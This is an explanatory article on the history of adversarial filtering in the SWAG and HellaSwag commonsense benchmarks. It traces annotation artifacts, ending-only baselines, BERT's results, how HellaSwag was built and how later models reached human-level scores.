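# Why adversarial filtering was invented for the SWAG and HellaSwag benchmarks

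## The problem of telltale wrong answers, and how SWAG tried to remove them

SWAG and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests of everyday common sense for software that processes language. They were introduced in *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) and *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019). Both groups worked at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Each question describes a situation and offers four ways it might continue. One is right, and the other three are distractors, which are wrong answers written by a language model. Both groups used a procedure called adversarial filtering to decide which distractors to keep.

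A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare systems. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text which words are likely to appear together. Researchers usually adapt a language model to a benchmark by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that task. So a benchmark normally has a training portion and a test portion, and a model can learn any pattern that appears in both, including patterns nobody intended.

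SWAG grew out of natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). Commonsense natural language inference is looser. The system reads a description of a situation and picks the most plausible of several endings. If a woman opens the hood of her car, that doesn't entail that she then examines the engine, but most people would expect her to.

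### Clues in human-written answers

Before SWAG, researchers usually paid people to write wrong answers. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016), in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, did this for their Story Cloze Test, in which a system reads a four-sentence story and chooses the sensible one of two closing sentences. They built it to replace an older test, in which systems guessed a missing event in a chain of events. That test no longer measured much, because systems could do very well by ranking the guesses by how common each event was overall. In the new test, the same person wrote both endings to a story so that differences between authors could not give the answer away, and nine baseline programs scored roughly at chance.

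Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, then got 72.4% of the questions right with a program that used only the endings, not the stories. Chance is 50%, and the best system of the time was only 2.3 points above their result. Their program was a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, based on the length of an ending, short runs of words and runs of four characters. It worked because people write differently when asked for a bad ending. Wrong endings more often opened with a proper name and used more negative words such as "hates". Right endings had more adjectives and were slightly longer, averaging 8.75 words against 8.47. These features have no bearing on whether an ending fits its story, but adding them to a language model that also used the stories raised accuracy to 75.2%, a new record for the test.

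An ending-only test scores a model that sees the answers but not the question. A high score shows a flaw in the benchmark, because a system can do well while ignoring the question it is supposed to reason about.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) ran the NLI version of this check by hiding the premise and keeping the hypothesis. They used SNLI (Stanford Natural Language Inference) and its successor MultiNLI, two very large datasets. Crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online, had read each premise and written one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory hypothesis. The researchers trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, whereas always guessing the most common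 label gets about 34% and 35% respectively. They called what they found annotation artifacts, meaning unintended patterns in how people phrase answers that give away which one is right.

One SNLI example shows these patterns. Its premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis mentions "at least three people", the neutral one adds a motive (she is providing for her family), and the contradiction contains the word "not". Workers apparently used formulas to finish the job quickly, and they may have learned some from the instructions, whose sample answers used the same tricks. The word "cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the underlying photographs showed dogs.

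These clues inflated scores. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test questions into those fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone and those it had not, then tested three leading NLI models on each group. The best model scored 93.4% on the questions fastText had got right and 72.7% on the rest.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of check on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. They got 69.0% on SNLI, and the largest relative gains over guessing came in the two datasets where people had written the hypotheses. Automatic templates also leave clues, so removing human writers may not be enough to fix the problem. In a dataset whose sentence pairs were generated from such templates, a model that saw only the hypothesis scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for guessing the most common label and 80.6% for the best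 published system.

### The reasoning behind SWAG

Roy Schwartz and Yejin Choi had worked on the Story Cloze study, Schwartz had also worked on the SNLI one, and both were among the four authors of SWAG. The argument for their new method runs roughly like this:

1. People who write wrong answers to order leave clues in the wording.
2. A model trained on those answers learns the clues, and its score rises without any gain in common sense.
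3. A language model can write wrong answers in whatever quantity researchers want.
4. A classifier can look for clues in that pile, so researchers can discard the answers it spots and keep the ones it cannot tell from the truth.

The evidence for the first two steps was strong by 2018. The third only provides more wrong answers, because machine-written text has its own patterns, as the template result suggests. The approach therefore depends entirely on the fourth step, where "cannot tell from the truth" always means that one particular classifier cannot tell the difference.

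Another remedy was to give writers better instructions. Schwartz and colleagues tried their Story Cloze classifier on COPA, a set of 1,000 questions about causes and effects whose makers had told the writers to be brief and to avoid names and slang. It scored 53.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Schwartz and colleagues granted that COPA's small size might explain part of this, but the result does suggest that good instructions help. It is harder to write as many questions as modern models train on. SWAG has about 113,000, which cost $23,000 in total, or 20 cents each. Its workers only had to judge endings, not write them. The price per question was still only somewhat lower than the 26 cents Mostafazadeh and colleagues had paid for each five-sentence story, before anybody wrote an alternative ending.

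Another option was to delete the easy questions from an existing dataset. Gururangan and colleagues considered this but saw that it would create new artifacts. If every contradiction containing "no" were removed, for example, "no" would then point to the other two labels. Among other things, they proposed that future dataset builders use adversarial systems to flag examples that rely on overused patterns. Adversarial filtering is close to that proposal, except that it replaces the answers it flags and then checks again with a newly trained classifier. If one round of replacements creates a new pattern, a later round may catch it.

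### How the filtering works

Zellers and colleagues made the questions from pairs of consecutive video captions. The captions came from two collections, one describing YouTube clips of activities such as gymnastics and guitar playing, and the other describing scenes from films. The researchers split the second caption after its opening noun phrase. The first caption plus that noun phrase is the context, and the rest is the true ending, which describes what happened next in the video. One context is "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and its true ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys."

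SWAG used a language model, called the generator, to write the candidate wrong answers. The generator was an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes text one word at a time. The researchers trained it on books and fine-tuned it on the captions, and it produced 1,023 different endings for each context. They avoided beam search, a common technique for finding a language model's most probable wording, because its output would have been too predictable and therefore easy to tell from human captions. The resulting endings tended to stay on topic while making little physical sense, as intended. One of the distractors in the piano question has the woman sitting on a bench "as her sister plays with the doll."

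From 1,023 candidates per context the filter had to find nine. Starting with some set of nine for every context, it repeats the following steps:

1. Split the contexts at random into a training portion of 80% and a test portion of 20%.
2. On the training portion, train the discriminator, which is the classifier that tells real endings from generated ones.
3. In the test portion, use the discriminator to score the true ending and the current distractors of each context. A distractor that scores below the true ending counts as easy.
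4. Swap two easy distractors in each of these contexts for unused candidates that score higher than the ones they replace.
5. Draw a new random split and go round again, until the discriminator's accuracy settles.

Each round changes only the contexts in the test portion, a fifth of the total. The split changes every round, so the other contexts reach the test portion in later rounds. The discriminator is never trained on the contexts it evaluates.

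In a simplified example with invented scores, one context has three distractors instead of nine. The discriminator gives the true ending 0.7 and the distractors 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The 0.8 distractor stays because the discriminator already rates it as more likely to be real than the true ending. The distractors at 0.2 and 0.5 are easy, so the filter swaps them for two unused candidates that score 0.6 and 0.9. The swap reduces the number of distractors that score below the true ending from two to one.

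The 0.6 candidate qualifies under the paper's pseudocode, which only requires a replacement to score higher than the distractor it replaces. The paper's prose describes replacements as endings that the discriminator misclassifies, which would require a score above 0.7. Potts's slides for a Stanford course, *Analysis methods in NLP*, also give the stricter rule, which is to keep a sample if the model gets it wrong. Under the looser rule, the 0.6 ending is still easy for the discriminator, so it is a candidate for removal the next time its context comes up, unless a newly trained discriminator scores it higher. Under either rule, the distractors come to look more like real endings over many rounds.

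The discriminator combined four small models. One used the lengths of the context and ending together with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a piece of text. Another averaged numerical representations of the words in the second sentence. A third used runs of two to five words. The last took the sentence as a sequence in which every word outside the 100 most common was replaced by its part-of-speech tag. To save computing time, the early rounds used only the perplexity model. Filtering against it did little to lower the combined accuracy of all four, which fell substantially only after the other three were added. Over the whole process, accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. So even among four fairly simple models, endings that one model failed to detect could still be obvious to another.

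### What "adversarial" means here

Zellers and colleagues also gave a formal definition of the thing they were after. Let $D$ be a dataset of $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its correct label. Let $f_\theta$ be a classifier with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and let $L$ be its loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. Take out example $i$, train the classifier on everything else, and measure its loss on the missing example. Then do the same for every other example and average the results:

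$$I(D, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_{\theta_i^*}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big), \qquad \theta_i^* = \arg\min_\theta L\big(f_\theta,\, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big)$$

The dataset is adversarial for $f$ when $I(D, f)$ is high, meaning that what $f$ learns from the rest of the data does not help it with an example it has not seen. Computing $I(D, f)$ exactly would require training $f$ once per example. The filter also has to choose among separate candidates, so it cannot use gradient-based training, which needs a smooth quantity to adjust. SWAG therefore uses the rounds of random splits as a practical substitute.

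The definition has two limits that matter for what happened later. It applies to a dataset and one family of models, so it guarantees nothing about models outside that family. It also doesn't mention common sense or human performance. A quiz with answers chosen by coin toss would satisfy it, since no amount of training would help anyone predict the next toss.

That is why the method ends with a human check. On the *SWAG* (2018) website, Zellers, Bisk, Schwartz and Choi describe distractors chosen "to fool machines but not humans", and the filter only selects for fooling machines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw each context with six endings, the true one and five of the nine that had survived the filter. They marked each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best and second best. If the true ending made the top two, which happened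 73.7% of the time, the question could stay, without any generated endings that the worker had called best or gibberish. Workers rated a third of the generated endings likely, so without the check SWAG would have had many questions with two defensible answers.

Sometimes a worker ranked a generated ending first and the true one second. The researchers then made an extra training question with the generated ending as the right answer. In 25,618 of the 113,557 questions, all the options are machine-written, and the researchers kept these questions out of the validation and test sets. Workers mostly agreed with one another on the first 1,000 questions, and a single worker judged each of the rest.

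### First results, and the clues that remained

Five workers voting together got 88% on a sample of 100 questions, and a single worker got 82.8%. The best model, ESIM+ELMo, scored 59.2%, where random guessing gets 25%. It was an NLI system that took its word representations from a language model called ELMo.

fastText, the classifier that had labelled 67.0% of SNLI from the hypotheses alone, managed 29.0% on SWAG. The two baselines differ, so the fairer comparison is between margins: about 33 points above guessing on SNLI and 4 on SWAG. Picking the shortest ending every time scored 27.0%, which means the human check had not brought back much of a length clue. Against the kind of artifact that Gururangan and colleagues had documented, then, the filter worked. It would have been odd if it hadn't, given that a bag-of-words model much like fastText was one of the four discriminators.

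Stronger models scored well above the 25% expected by chance on the ending-only test. An LSTM that used ELMo's representations picked the right ending about 43% of the time without any context. With the full context, the same model reached 50.6%, so it could get about 18 of its 26 points above chance from the endings alone. ESIM+ELMo scored 45.7% when given only the second sentence, which put it above chance by about three fifths of its margin with the full context.

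Some of this may be legitimate. Poliak and colleagues distinguish between a model that does well without the premise because it has picked up facts about the world and one that has picked up quirks of the data, and only the quirks are clearly a defect. SWAG gives the example "rides a horse using a hose", which is silly whatever came before it. It deliberately left such oddities alone and filtered only on style. Workers also explained why the true ending was better than a wrong one that ESIM+ELMo had preferred. In just over half the cases they said it fitted the context better, but in about a third they said the wrong ending was malformed or implausible in any context. A model that spots such endings has arguably used a little common sense. We can't tell from the 2018 experiments how much of the 43% came from that and how much from style.

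Zellers and colleagues said they expected subtle artifacts to remain, because their filters used only the style of the second sentence, and they suspected that the models with ELMo were already using these artifacts. But the best model still scored almost 29 points below people, which they took as a sign that solving SWAG would require more than leftover clues. They also noted that anyone could run the filter again with better models. The gap closed almost immediately when BERT, a new language model from Google, scored over 86%, as Zellers and colleagues reported in the HellaSwag paper.

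## How BERT solved SWAG, and how HellaSwag was built in reply

SWAG came out in August 2018. Two months later, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported that their new language model, BERT, had scored 86.3% on the SWAG test set. The previous best model, ESIM+ELMo, had scored 59.2%. BERT also scored slightly higher than the human expert, SWAG's first author Rowan Zellers, who got 85.0%, but lower than five crowd workers, who got 88.0%.

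Both human scores come from the same 100 questions, so each has a margin of error of about six points either way. BERT's score comes from 20,000 questions. BERT was near human level, but the human sample was too small to determine whether it was above or below.

BERT is a neural network that Google first trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books. This pretraining consisted of two exercises. In one, BERT guessed words that the researchers had hidden. In the other, it judged whether the second of two passages followed the first in the source or came from somewhere else at random, and it was right 97% to 98% of the time. SWAG is a harder version of the second exercise because its wrong endings stay on topic.

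To fine-tune BERT on SWAG, Devlin and colleagues joined the context to each of the four endings in turn. BERT turned each of the four resulting texts into a list of numbers $C_i$, and the probability it gave to ending $i$ was

$$P_i = \frac{e^{V \cdot C_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{V \cdot C_j}}$$

where $V$ is a list of 1,024 numbers learned during fine-tuning. $V$ was the only part they added for SWAG, but fine-tuning also adjusted the 340 million numbers already inside BERT-Large, the bigger of the two versions. ESIM+ELMo had worked differently. It kept ELMo fixed and trained a separate network on top, which Zellers and colleagues suggest, in the HellaSwag paper, may have held it back.

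GPT, a language model from OpenAI that reads text only from left to right, also did well on SWAG. The first version of the BERT paper, whose results table Potts reproduces, gave no score for GPT, but a later version reported 78.0%, almost 19 points above the previous best model, ESIM+ELMo.

Cade Metz covered BERT's result for the New York Times on 19 November 2018, under the headline "Finally, a Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence". The article, which Picciano (2018) reposted in *Artificial Intelligence and a Machine That Can Finish Your Sentence!*, opened with SWAG's piano question. Metz wrote that BERT answered such questions "just as well as humans did", although nobody had designed it for the test. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told him that machines were still a long way from human common sense, but also called this a moment of "explosive progress". The HellaSwag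 paper quotes Metz's headline on its first page and is subtitled "Can a Machine Really Finish Your Sentence?"

### What BERT had learned from SWAG

Zellers and colleagues first varied how many SWAG questions BERT trained on. With only 64, it beat the 59% that ESIM+ELMo had reached using the whole training set of 73,000. It needed more than 16,000 to get close to human level, and after that its accuracy levelled off. The early jump is hard to interpret, because BERT may already have contained a lot of knowledge about everyday situations, or the giveaway in SWAG's distractors may have been so easy to detect that BERT could learn it from a few dozen examples.

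They then trained and tested BERT on altered versions of SWAG. On the normal version, it scored 86.7% on the validation set (a second set of held-back questions, used for experiments like these). When they removed the context and left only the endings, it still scored 74.8%, keeping about four fifths of its margin over guessing, compared with three fifths for ESIM+ELMo. BERT scored about 28 points higher than ESIM+ELMo with the context and about 29 points higher without it, so getting better at judging endings could account for the entire advance.

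Zellers and colleagues next put the context back and shuffled the words within each ending. Accuracy fell by less than 10 points, even though BERT had never seen shuffled text in pretraining. They concluded that BERT was mostly reasoning about which words go with which context. That seems right, but it's less damning than it sounds, because many SWAG questions may not depend on word order. Someone who reads that a woman sits down at a piano, and then sees "keys the her nervously on fingers sets", can also work out the answer.

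The most telling version removed the context and shuffled the words in each ending, leaving BERT with only four jumbled sets of words. It still scored 60.4%, a little above ESIM+ELMo's result on the intact questions. fastText, a simple word-counting classifier, had scored no more than about 30% on SWAG even with the words in order. The words in the endings therefore contained clues to the right answer that BERT could detect but fastText mostly missed.

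### Why the generator gets much of the blame

Adversarial filtering can only choose among endings that the generator has written. If all 1,023 candidates for a context share some telltale pattern, swapping one for another won't get rid of it.

To see whether this had happened, Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering on the YouTube captions with BERT-Large as the discriminator, starting each round from a fresh copy of the pretrained model. With endings from SWAG's old generator, BERT's accuracy leveled off at about 75%, compared with 25% for random guessing. With endings from a fine-tuned GPT, it fell below 30%. Only the generator differed between the two runs, so it accounts for the gap. The text from SWAG's LSTM was so unlike human writing that BERT could usually tell the two apart, whichever endings the filter kept.

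SWAG's discriminator was also a problem. In a later experiment, the researchers had GPT write endings for how-to articles and filtered them with the simple stylistic models from SWAG. This reduced BERT-Large's accuracy only marginally, so a strong generator helps little with a weak discriminator. The 75% result shows that a strong discriminator would not have made up for the weakness of SWAG's generator.

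### Solving a dataset and solving a task

The HellaSwag paper distinguishes between solving a dataset and solving the task behind it. In these terms, BERT had solved SWAG, a fixed set of questions with wrong endings from one particular generator. The broader task of commonsense natural language inference, where wrong endings can come from any source, was still open. Zellers and colleagues would call the task solved only when researchers can no longer use the latest models to build a new set of questions that is easy for people and hard for machines.

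The HellaSwag paper also described models like BERT as "rapid surface learners", meaning that they succeed on a dataset mostly by quickly picking up its surface patterns during fine-tuning.

The distinction seems sound to me as a matter of logic, but the phrase goes further than the SWAG experiments can support.

 

BERT scored 74.8% on SWAG without the contexts, so a high SWAG score is poor evidence of common sense. The result doesn't show that BERT has no common sense, though. The model that scored 74.8% was also trained separately, without contexts. Its score shows how much information the endings contain, but not how far the BERT that saw the contexts relied on the endings.

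Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) ran their own ending-only test in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* and drew the more modest conclusion. Their BERT scored 80.9% with the context and 70.0% without it, so the endings alone again gave it about four fifths of its margin over guessing. When they read through the distractors, they found repeated words and other signs of machine writing. They concluded that SWAG may be a poor test of common sense, but that the extra 10.9 points showed BERT had some "understanding" (their quotation marks) of the situations.

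The HellaSwag paper's numbers give some support for that. BERT got about 25% of questions wrong without the context and about 13% with it, so the context removed nearly half of its mistakes. For ESIM+ELMo, it removed only a quarter. BERT relied heavily on the endings, but it still seems to have used the context better than the older model did.

A more direct check is to change the situation and see whether the answer changes with it. Trichelair and colleagues did this with the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to. One sentence says that Emma did not pass the ball to Janie although she saw that she was open. Swapping the two names also swaps the right answer. On the 131 questions where the swap made sense, it lowered the accuracy of a combination of 14 language models from 63.4% to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This drop is evidence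 about how the models were answering, which an ending-only test can't provide. SWAG has no equivalent check, because its right answer is whatever happened next in the video.

### Building HellaSwag

Zellers and colleagues tested their claim by building HellaSwag, a new dataset without SWAG's giveaways. It has the same format as SWAG and about 70,000 questions. GPT replaced the LSTM as generator, and BERT-Large replaced the four small models as discriminator.

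HellaSwag kept the YouTube captions, dropped the film captions and added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles on topics from folding an origami owl to surviving a bank robbery. A WikiHow context has up to three sentences, and GPT had to write whole sentences to follow it, whereas the generated endings in SWAG only completed a sentence.

BERT's accuracy on the WikiHow questions started between 70% and 90%. Filtering lowered it to 35% when the endings were one sentence long, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. Longer endings give BERT more evidence that a machine wrote them. The benchmark also needs people to recognize the nonsense endings, and longer endings should make that easier too. Zellers and colleagues settled on two sentences and called this a "Goldilocks" zone, where GPT's endings are mostly nonsense to people but BERT often mistakes them for real ones.

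The evidence for the human half of this claim is weaker. After filtering, people got 93.5% of the WikiHow questions right but only 60% of the caption questions. The WikiHow endings averaged 41 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the caption endings 13, and the researchers hypothesized that this difference in length explained the gap. But how-to articles and video captions also differ in other ways, so testing people on WikiHow endings of different lengths would have been a cleaner comparison.

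The 60% was a problem because it meant that many of GPT's caption endings were about as good as the real ones. It also makes the earlier refiltering result look less impressive. Some of the questions that pushed BERT below 30% had more than one reasonable answer, and a model can't be expected to predict which one the video showed.

SWAG had mostly relied on one worker per question. For HellaSwag, the researchers had workers check the questions over several rounds. After each round, they replaced the generated endings that the worker had found too realistic and showed the new set to the next worker. They used each worker's record to estimate how far to trust that worker's choices. At the end, they kept the 25,000 caption contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts on which people were most likely to pick the true ending. Human accuracy on the captions rose from 60% to 94%, and BERT's rose from 25.5%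 after filtering to 51.7% on the final test questions.

Last, they held some categories of activity out of the training set. Half of the validation and test questions come from these categories, such as sharpening knives, and the other half come from categories that appear in training, such as shaving. A model that has only learned what usually happens in shaving videos should do worse on questions about sharpening knives.

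### The launch results

Zellers and colleagues date the first scores on the HellaSwag leaderboard to 19 May 2019, seven months after BERT's result on SWAG. The table shows them beside the SWAG scores.

| | SWAG | HellaSwag | Categories seen in training | Held-out categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people voting | 88.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| BERT-Large | 86.3% | 47.3% | 49.7% | 45.0% |
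| GPT | 78.0% | 41.7% | 44.0% | 39.3% |
| ESIM+ELMo | 59.2% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 32.3% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

BERT's accuracy fell by almost five points on unfamiliar categories, while human accuracy did not fall. This fits the idea that fine-tuning had taught BERT about particular activities, but the drop is small compared with the gap of nearly fifty points between BERT and people.

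The researchers selected questions that would widen the gap between people and BERT. They kept distractors that BERT mistook for real endings, then kept the contexts on which people agreed most. So 47.3% isn't an estimate of how well BERT would handle everyday situations in general. It does show that BERT struggles with many situations people find easy, even after training on tens of thousands of similar questions. The other models struggled too, although the filter had never used them as discriminators. GPT may have been at a disadvantage because it had written the distractors, but ESIM+ELMo had no part in the process and still fell by 26 points. BERT-Large scored highest, even though the filter had targeted it.

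Zellers and colleagues also trained BERT on one dataset and tested it on the other. After training on SWAG, it scored 34.6% on HellaSwag, about 12 points less than after training on HellaSwag itself. On HellaSwag's WikiHow questions it scored 28%, barely better than guessing. They took this to mean that BERT had hardly needed general common sense to solve SWAG. This is their best evidence for calling BERT a "surface learner", though the filter had selected HellaSwag's distractors because they fooled BERT.

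The reverse test gets less attention in the paper and suggests the opposite. BERT trained on HellaSwag scored 69% on SWAG's film captions, so what it had learned carried over rather well. It had seen no film captions in fine-tuning and none of the old LSTM generator's distractors, so it can't have learned the quirks of either from HellaSwag. Maybe it had learned to spot machine-written text in general, and the LSTM's was easy to spot, or maybe it knew something about what people do next.

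One of the knife questions shows the kind of mistake BERT made. Two men are in a room, and one of them puts a little lubricant on a sharpening stone, picks up a knife and explains how to sharpen it. In the true ending, he stops and slices some paper to show how sharp the knife has become. BERT gave nearly all the probability to an ending in which he "uses a sharpener to smooth out the stone using the knife". The words in that ending fit the scene, but it reverses the roles of the knife and the stone. A model that relies on which words belong together will favor it. The true ending involves paper, which the context never mentions, and choosing it depends on knowing why someone would cut paper after sharpening a knife.

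BERT did reject the other two distractors, and one of them shows that HellaSwag had not removed every clue. In it, the man "bends down and grabs the knife and remove the appliance". A model could sensibly rule this ending out because no appliance has been mentioned, but "remove" should also be "removes", so a model could reject it on grammar alone. *What the HellaSwag?* (2025) later listed bad grammar among the reasons to doubt the benchmark's construct validity, meaning whether it measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

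## How fast models caught up with HellaSwag, and what their scores measured

In May 2019 nobody had a better model than BERT to test on HellaSwag, so Zellers and colleagues made two estimates of how well future models would do. For the first, they weakened the filter. They rebuilt the WikiHow questions with several different discriminators, left out the human check, and had BERT-Large answer each version. When the discriminator was BERT-Base, which has a third as many parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) as BERT-Large, BERT-Large scored 63%. That was about 30 points below the 93.5% that people had scored on WikiHow questions that had not gone through the human check.

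But BERT-Base and BERT-Large were trained on the same text with the same tasks, and differ mainly in size. The 63% was therefore a fair guide to how a bigger BERT might do on HellaSwag, though a poor one to how a BERT of the same size might do with better training.

### A forecast of a billion hours

The second estimate was a trend line. Zellers and colleagues compared models' HellaSwag accuracy with the computing time that had gone into pretraining them. They converted all the times into hours on an RTX 2080 Ti, a fast graphics card (GPU) of the day. Some of the models had run on Google's own TPU chips, so the conversion relied on a hardware model called Roofline and mostly considered how quickly each chip could load data into memory. They called the result a rough estimate. The line had the form

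$$A(h) = a + b\,\log_{10} h$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $h$ is the number of GPU-hours, and $b$ is the number of points that each tenfold increase in computing adds. Extending the line to human accuracy gave $10^9$ GPU-hours, or more than 100,000 years on one card, unless algorithms or hardware improved.

The extrapolation relied on a line through about four points at most, because the paper tested only four pretrained language models (ELMo, GPT, BERT-Base and BERT-Large). Their best scores ranged from 33% to 47%, and the extrapolation covered another 48 percentage points. BERT-Large, the model the filter was designed to fool, had the highest score. That probably made the line too flat at the top, which would push the forecast further out.

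### What happened

The table combines the leaderboard that Zellers and colleagues kept on the HellaSwag website with two results that other groups published elsewhere.

| Date | Model | Overall | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2019 | BERT-Large | 47.3% | 51.7% | 45.0% |
| 25 July 2019 | Grover-Mega | 75.4% | 64.8% | 81.2% |
| 25 July 2019 | RoBERTa | 85.2% | 74.6% | 90.9% |
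| 23 March 2020 | ALUM | 85.6% | 77.1% | 90.1% |
| March 2021 | UNICORN | 93.9% | – | – |
| October 2022 | CompassMTL | 95.9% | – | – |
| 8 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 95.3% | 90.1% | 98.0% |
| – | People | 95.6% | 94.0% | 96.5% |

RoBERTa's score came 67 days after the first HellaSwag scores and closed about 78% of the gap between BERT-Large and people. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, had set out to replicate BERT and concluded that it was "significantly undertrained". They kept BERT-Large's architecture and its word-guessing exercise, but used 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16 and showed the model about 16 times as many passages. They also dropped BERT's other exercise, judging whether one passage follows another, so that exercise evidently wasn't essential for doing well on HellaSwag.

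The first 100,000 training steps took about a day on 1,024 V100 GPUs. The best version ran for 500,000 steps, which at the same speed would take about five days, or roughly 120,000 GPU-hours.

Suppose that BERT-Large was on the trend line at 10,000 hours. Then $b = (95.6 - 47.3)/(9 - 4) \approx 9.7$ points per tenfold increase, and a score of 85.2% should have taken about 84 million hours. Moving BERT-Large to 1,000 or 100,000 hours changes that estimate only to 51 million or 138 million. A V100 is faster than an RTX 2080 Ti, but even if each V100 hour counts double, RoBERTa used at most 1/200 of the computing that the line implied.

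RoBERTa didn't strictly refute the forecast, which was conditional on algorithms and hardware staying as they were. But the improvements that Zellers and colleagues named were new architectures and better pretraining objectives, and RoBERTa needed neither. The forecast wrongly took the accuracy of early 2019 models as a guide to what a given amount of computing could achieve, when their developers had not yet worked out how to train them well. The straight line was also a weak assumption, since accuracy on a multiple-choice test need not rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing.

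A later extrapolation also went wrong. The forum post *Predictions for GPT-N* fitted trends to eight sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and listed HellaSwag among the tests where increasing the model's size would apparently not bring great results. Its author judged many of the trends by eye and warned readers to treat them only as an indication.

### From 85% to human level

Models took much longer to gain the last ten points than the first 38. The best score on the HellaSwag website rose by only 0.4 points in the eight months after RoBERTa.

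The next big improvement came from Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. The team included Yejin Choi, who had worked on both SWAG and HellaSwag. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, they fine-tuned T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, on six commonsense tests together and then on HellaSwag alone. The resulting model, UNICORN, scored 93.9% on HellaSwag. It set new records on all six tests, five of which had used some form of adversarial filtering.

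"UNICORN on RAINBOW" also used a smaller T5, with 770 million parameters, to measure how much training on the other five tests raised accuracy on each one. Accuracy on HellaSwag rose only from 82.8% to 83.0%, while the other tests gained between 1.3 and 2 points. HellaSwag may have gained less because it measures a different kind of common sense, or because its large training set left less to learn from the other tests. Most of UNICORN's improvement on HellaSwag seems to have come from using a bigger model.

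Relatively small models also reached the human score. In *Task Compass*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) passed it five months before GPT-4, scoring 95.94% on the Allen Institute's leaderboard against 95.60% for people. Their system, CompassMTL, combined three models with about 567 million parameters each. The same month, according to OpenCodePapers' *sentence completion on hellaswag*, a single model with 304 million parameters, fewer than BERT-Large, reached 95.6%.

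CompassMTL started from Microsoft's DeBERTaV3, which scored 95.1% on the validation questions after fine-tuning on HellaSwag alone. In DeBERTaV3's pretraining, a small network replaces some words in a text and the main network learns to spot the replacements. That task is similar to spotting machine-written endings, which may help explain why DeBERTaV3 beat the larger T5 by 12 points. These papers include no test of that explanation.

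GPT-4 got its 95.3% without fine-tuning on HellaSwag. OpenAI put ten example questions in the prompt and had the model answer the next one. BERT and RoBERTa had both lost more than four points on the held-out activity categories, but GPT-4 did slightly better on those than on the others, as one would expect from a model that hadn't been trained on either group.

GPT-4 scored 1.5 points higher than people on WikiHow questions but 3.9 points lower on video captions, a difference the overall score doesn't show. The human scores come from 200 questions of each kind, so their margins of error are about 2.5 points for WikiHow and 3.3 for captions. GPT-4's lead on WikiHow could easily be due to chance, but its deficit on captions is probably real.

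BERT scored higher on the captions than on WikiHow, but every strong model since has scored higher on WikiHow. The WikiHow endings are longer, which may help these later models, as it may help people. WikiHow articles are also on the open web, so a model's pretraining data can include the true endings.

### Answering without the question

Zellers and colleagues had foreseen that a high score on HellaSwag might be weak evidence of reasoning. They thought a model might need vastly more text to learn common knowledge without reasoning, because people rarely write down what everyone knows, such as that "at most two seconds" is a bad rule for stopping at a red light. They also thought future models might succeed by picking up spurious patterns, as BERT had on SWAG.

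*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of *What the HellaSwag?*, looked for such patterns. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 validation questions for a list of faults, and compared a sample of its judgments with those of two people. The model's judgments matched the people's about as well as the people's matched each other.

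Gemini found utterly implausible wording in the distractors of 85.1% of the questions, such as a recommendation of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. It also found bad grammar or typos in the distractors of 68.6% of questions, but in only 24.1% of the right answers.

HellaSwag's wrong endings were partly meant to be implausible, but readers can see what is wrong with the vinyl ending without reading the question. Chizhov and colleagues argue that a wrong ending should make sense by itself and be wrong only because it doesn't fit the situation.

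They then removed the questions and gave ten language models only the endings. In most runs, the model's choice was the ending whose words it rated most probable on average. About 68% of the choices matched those made with the question included. Replacing the question with "Lorem ipsum" filler gave similar results. All ten models got the same 18% of questions right without being given the question text.

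The 68% is less serious than it sounds, because a model that is usually right with the question and often right without it will give many matching answers even if the question helps. The change in accuracy is easier to interpret. Qwen 2.5, a model with 32 billion parameters, scored about 84% with the question and 62% without it, so it kept a little over three fifths of its margin over guessing. BERT had kept about four fifths on SWAG.

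By that comparison, HellaSwag's endings reveal less about the correct answer than SWAG's did, but still a lot. The comparison favors HellaSwag, though, because BERT had been trained on SWAG's endings alone, whereas the newer models had no such training. A model fine-tuned on HellaSwag's endings alone might well score above 62%.

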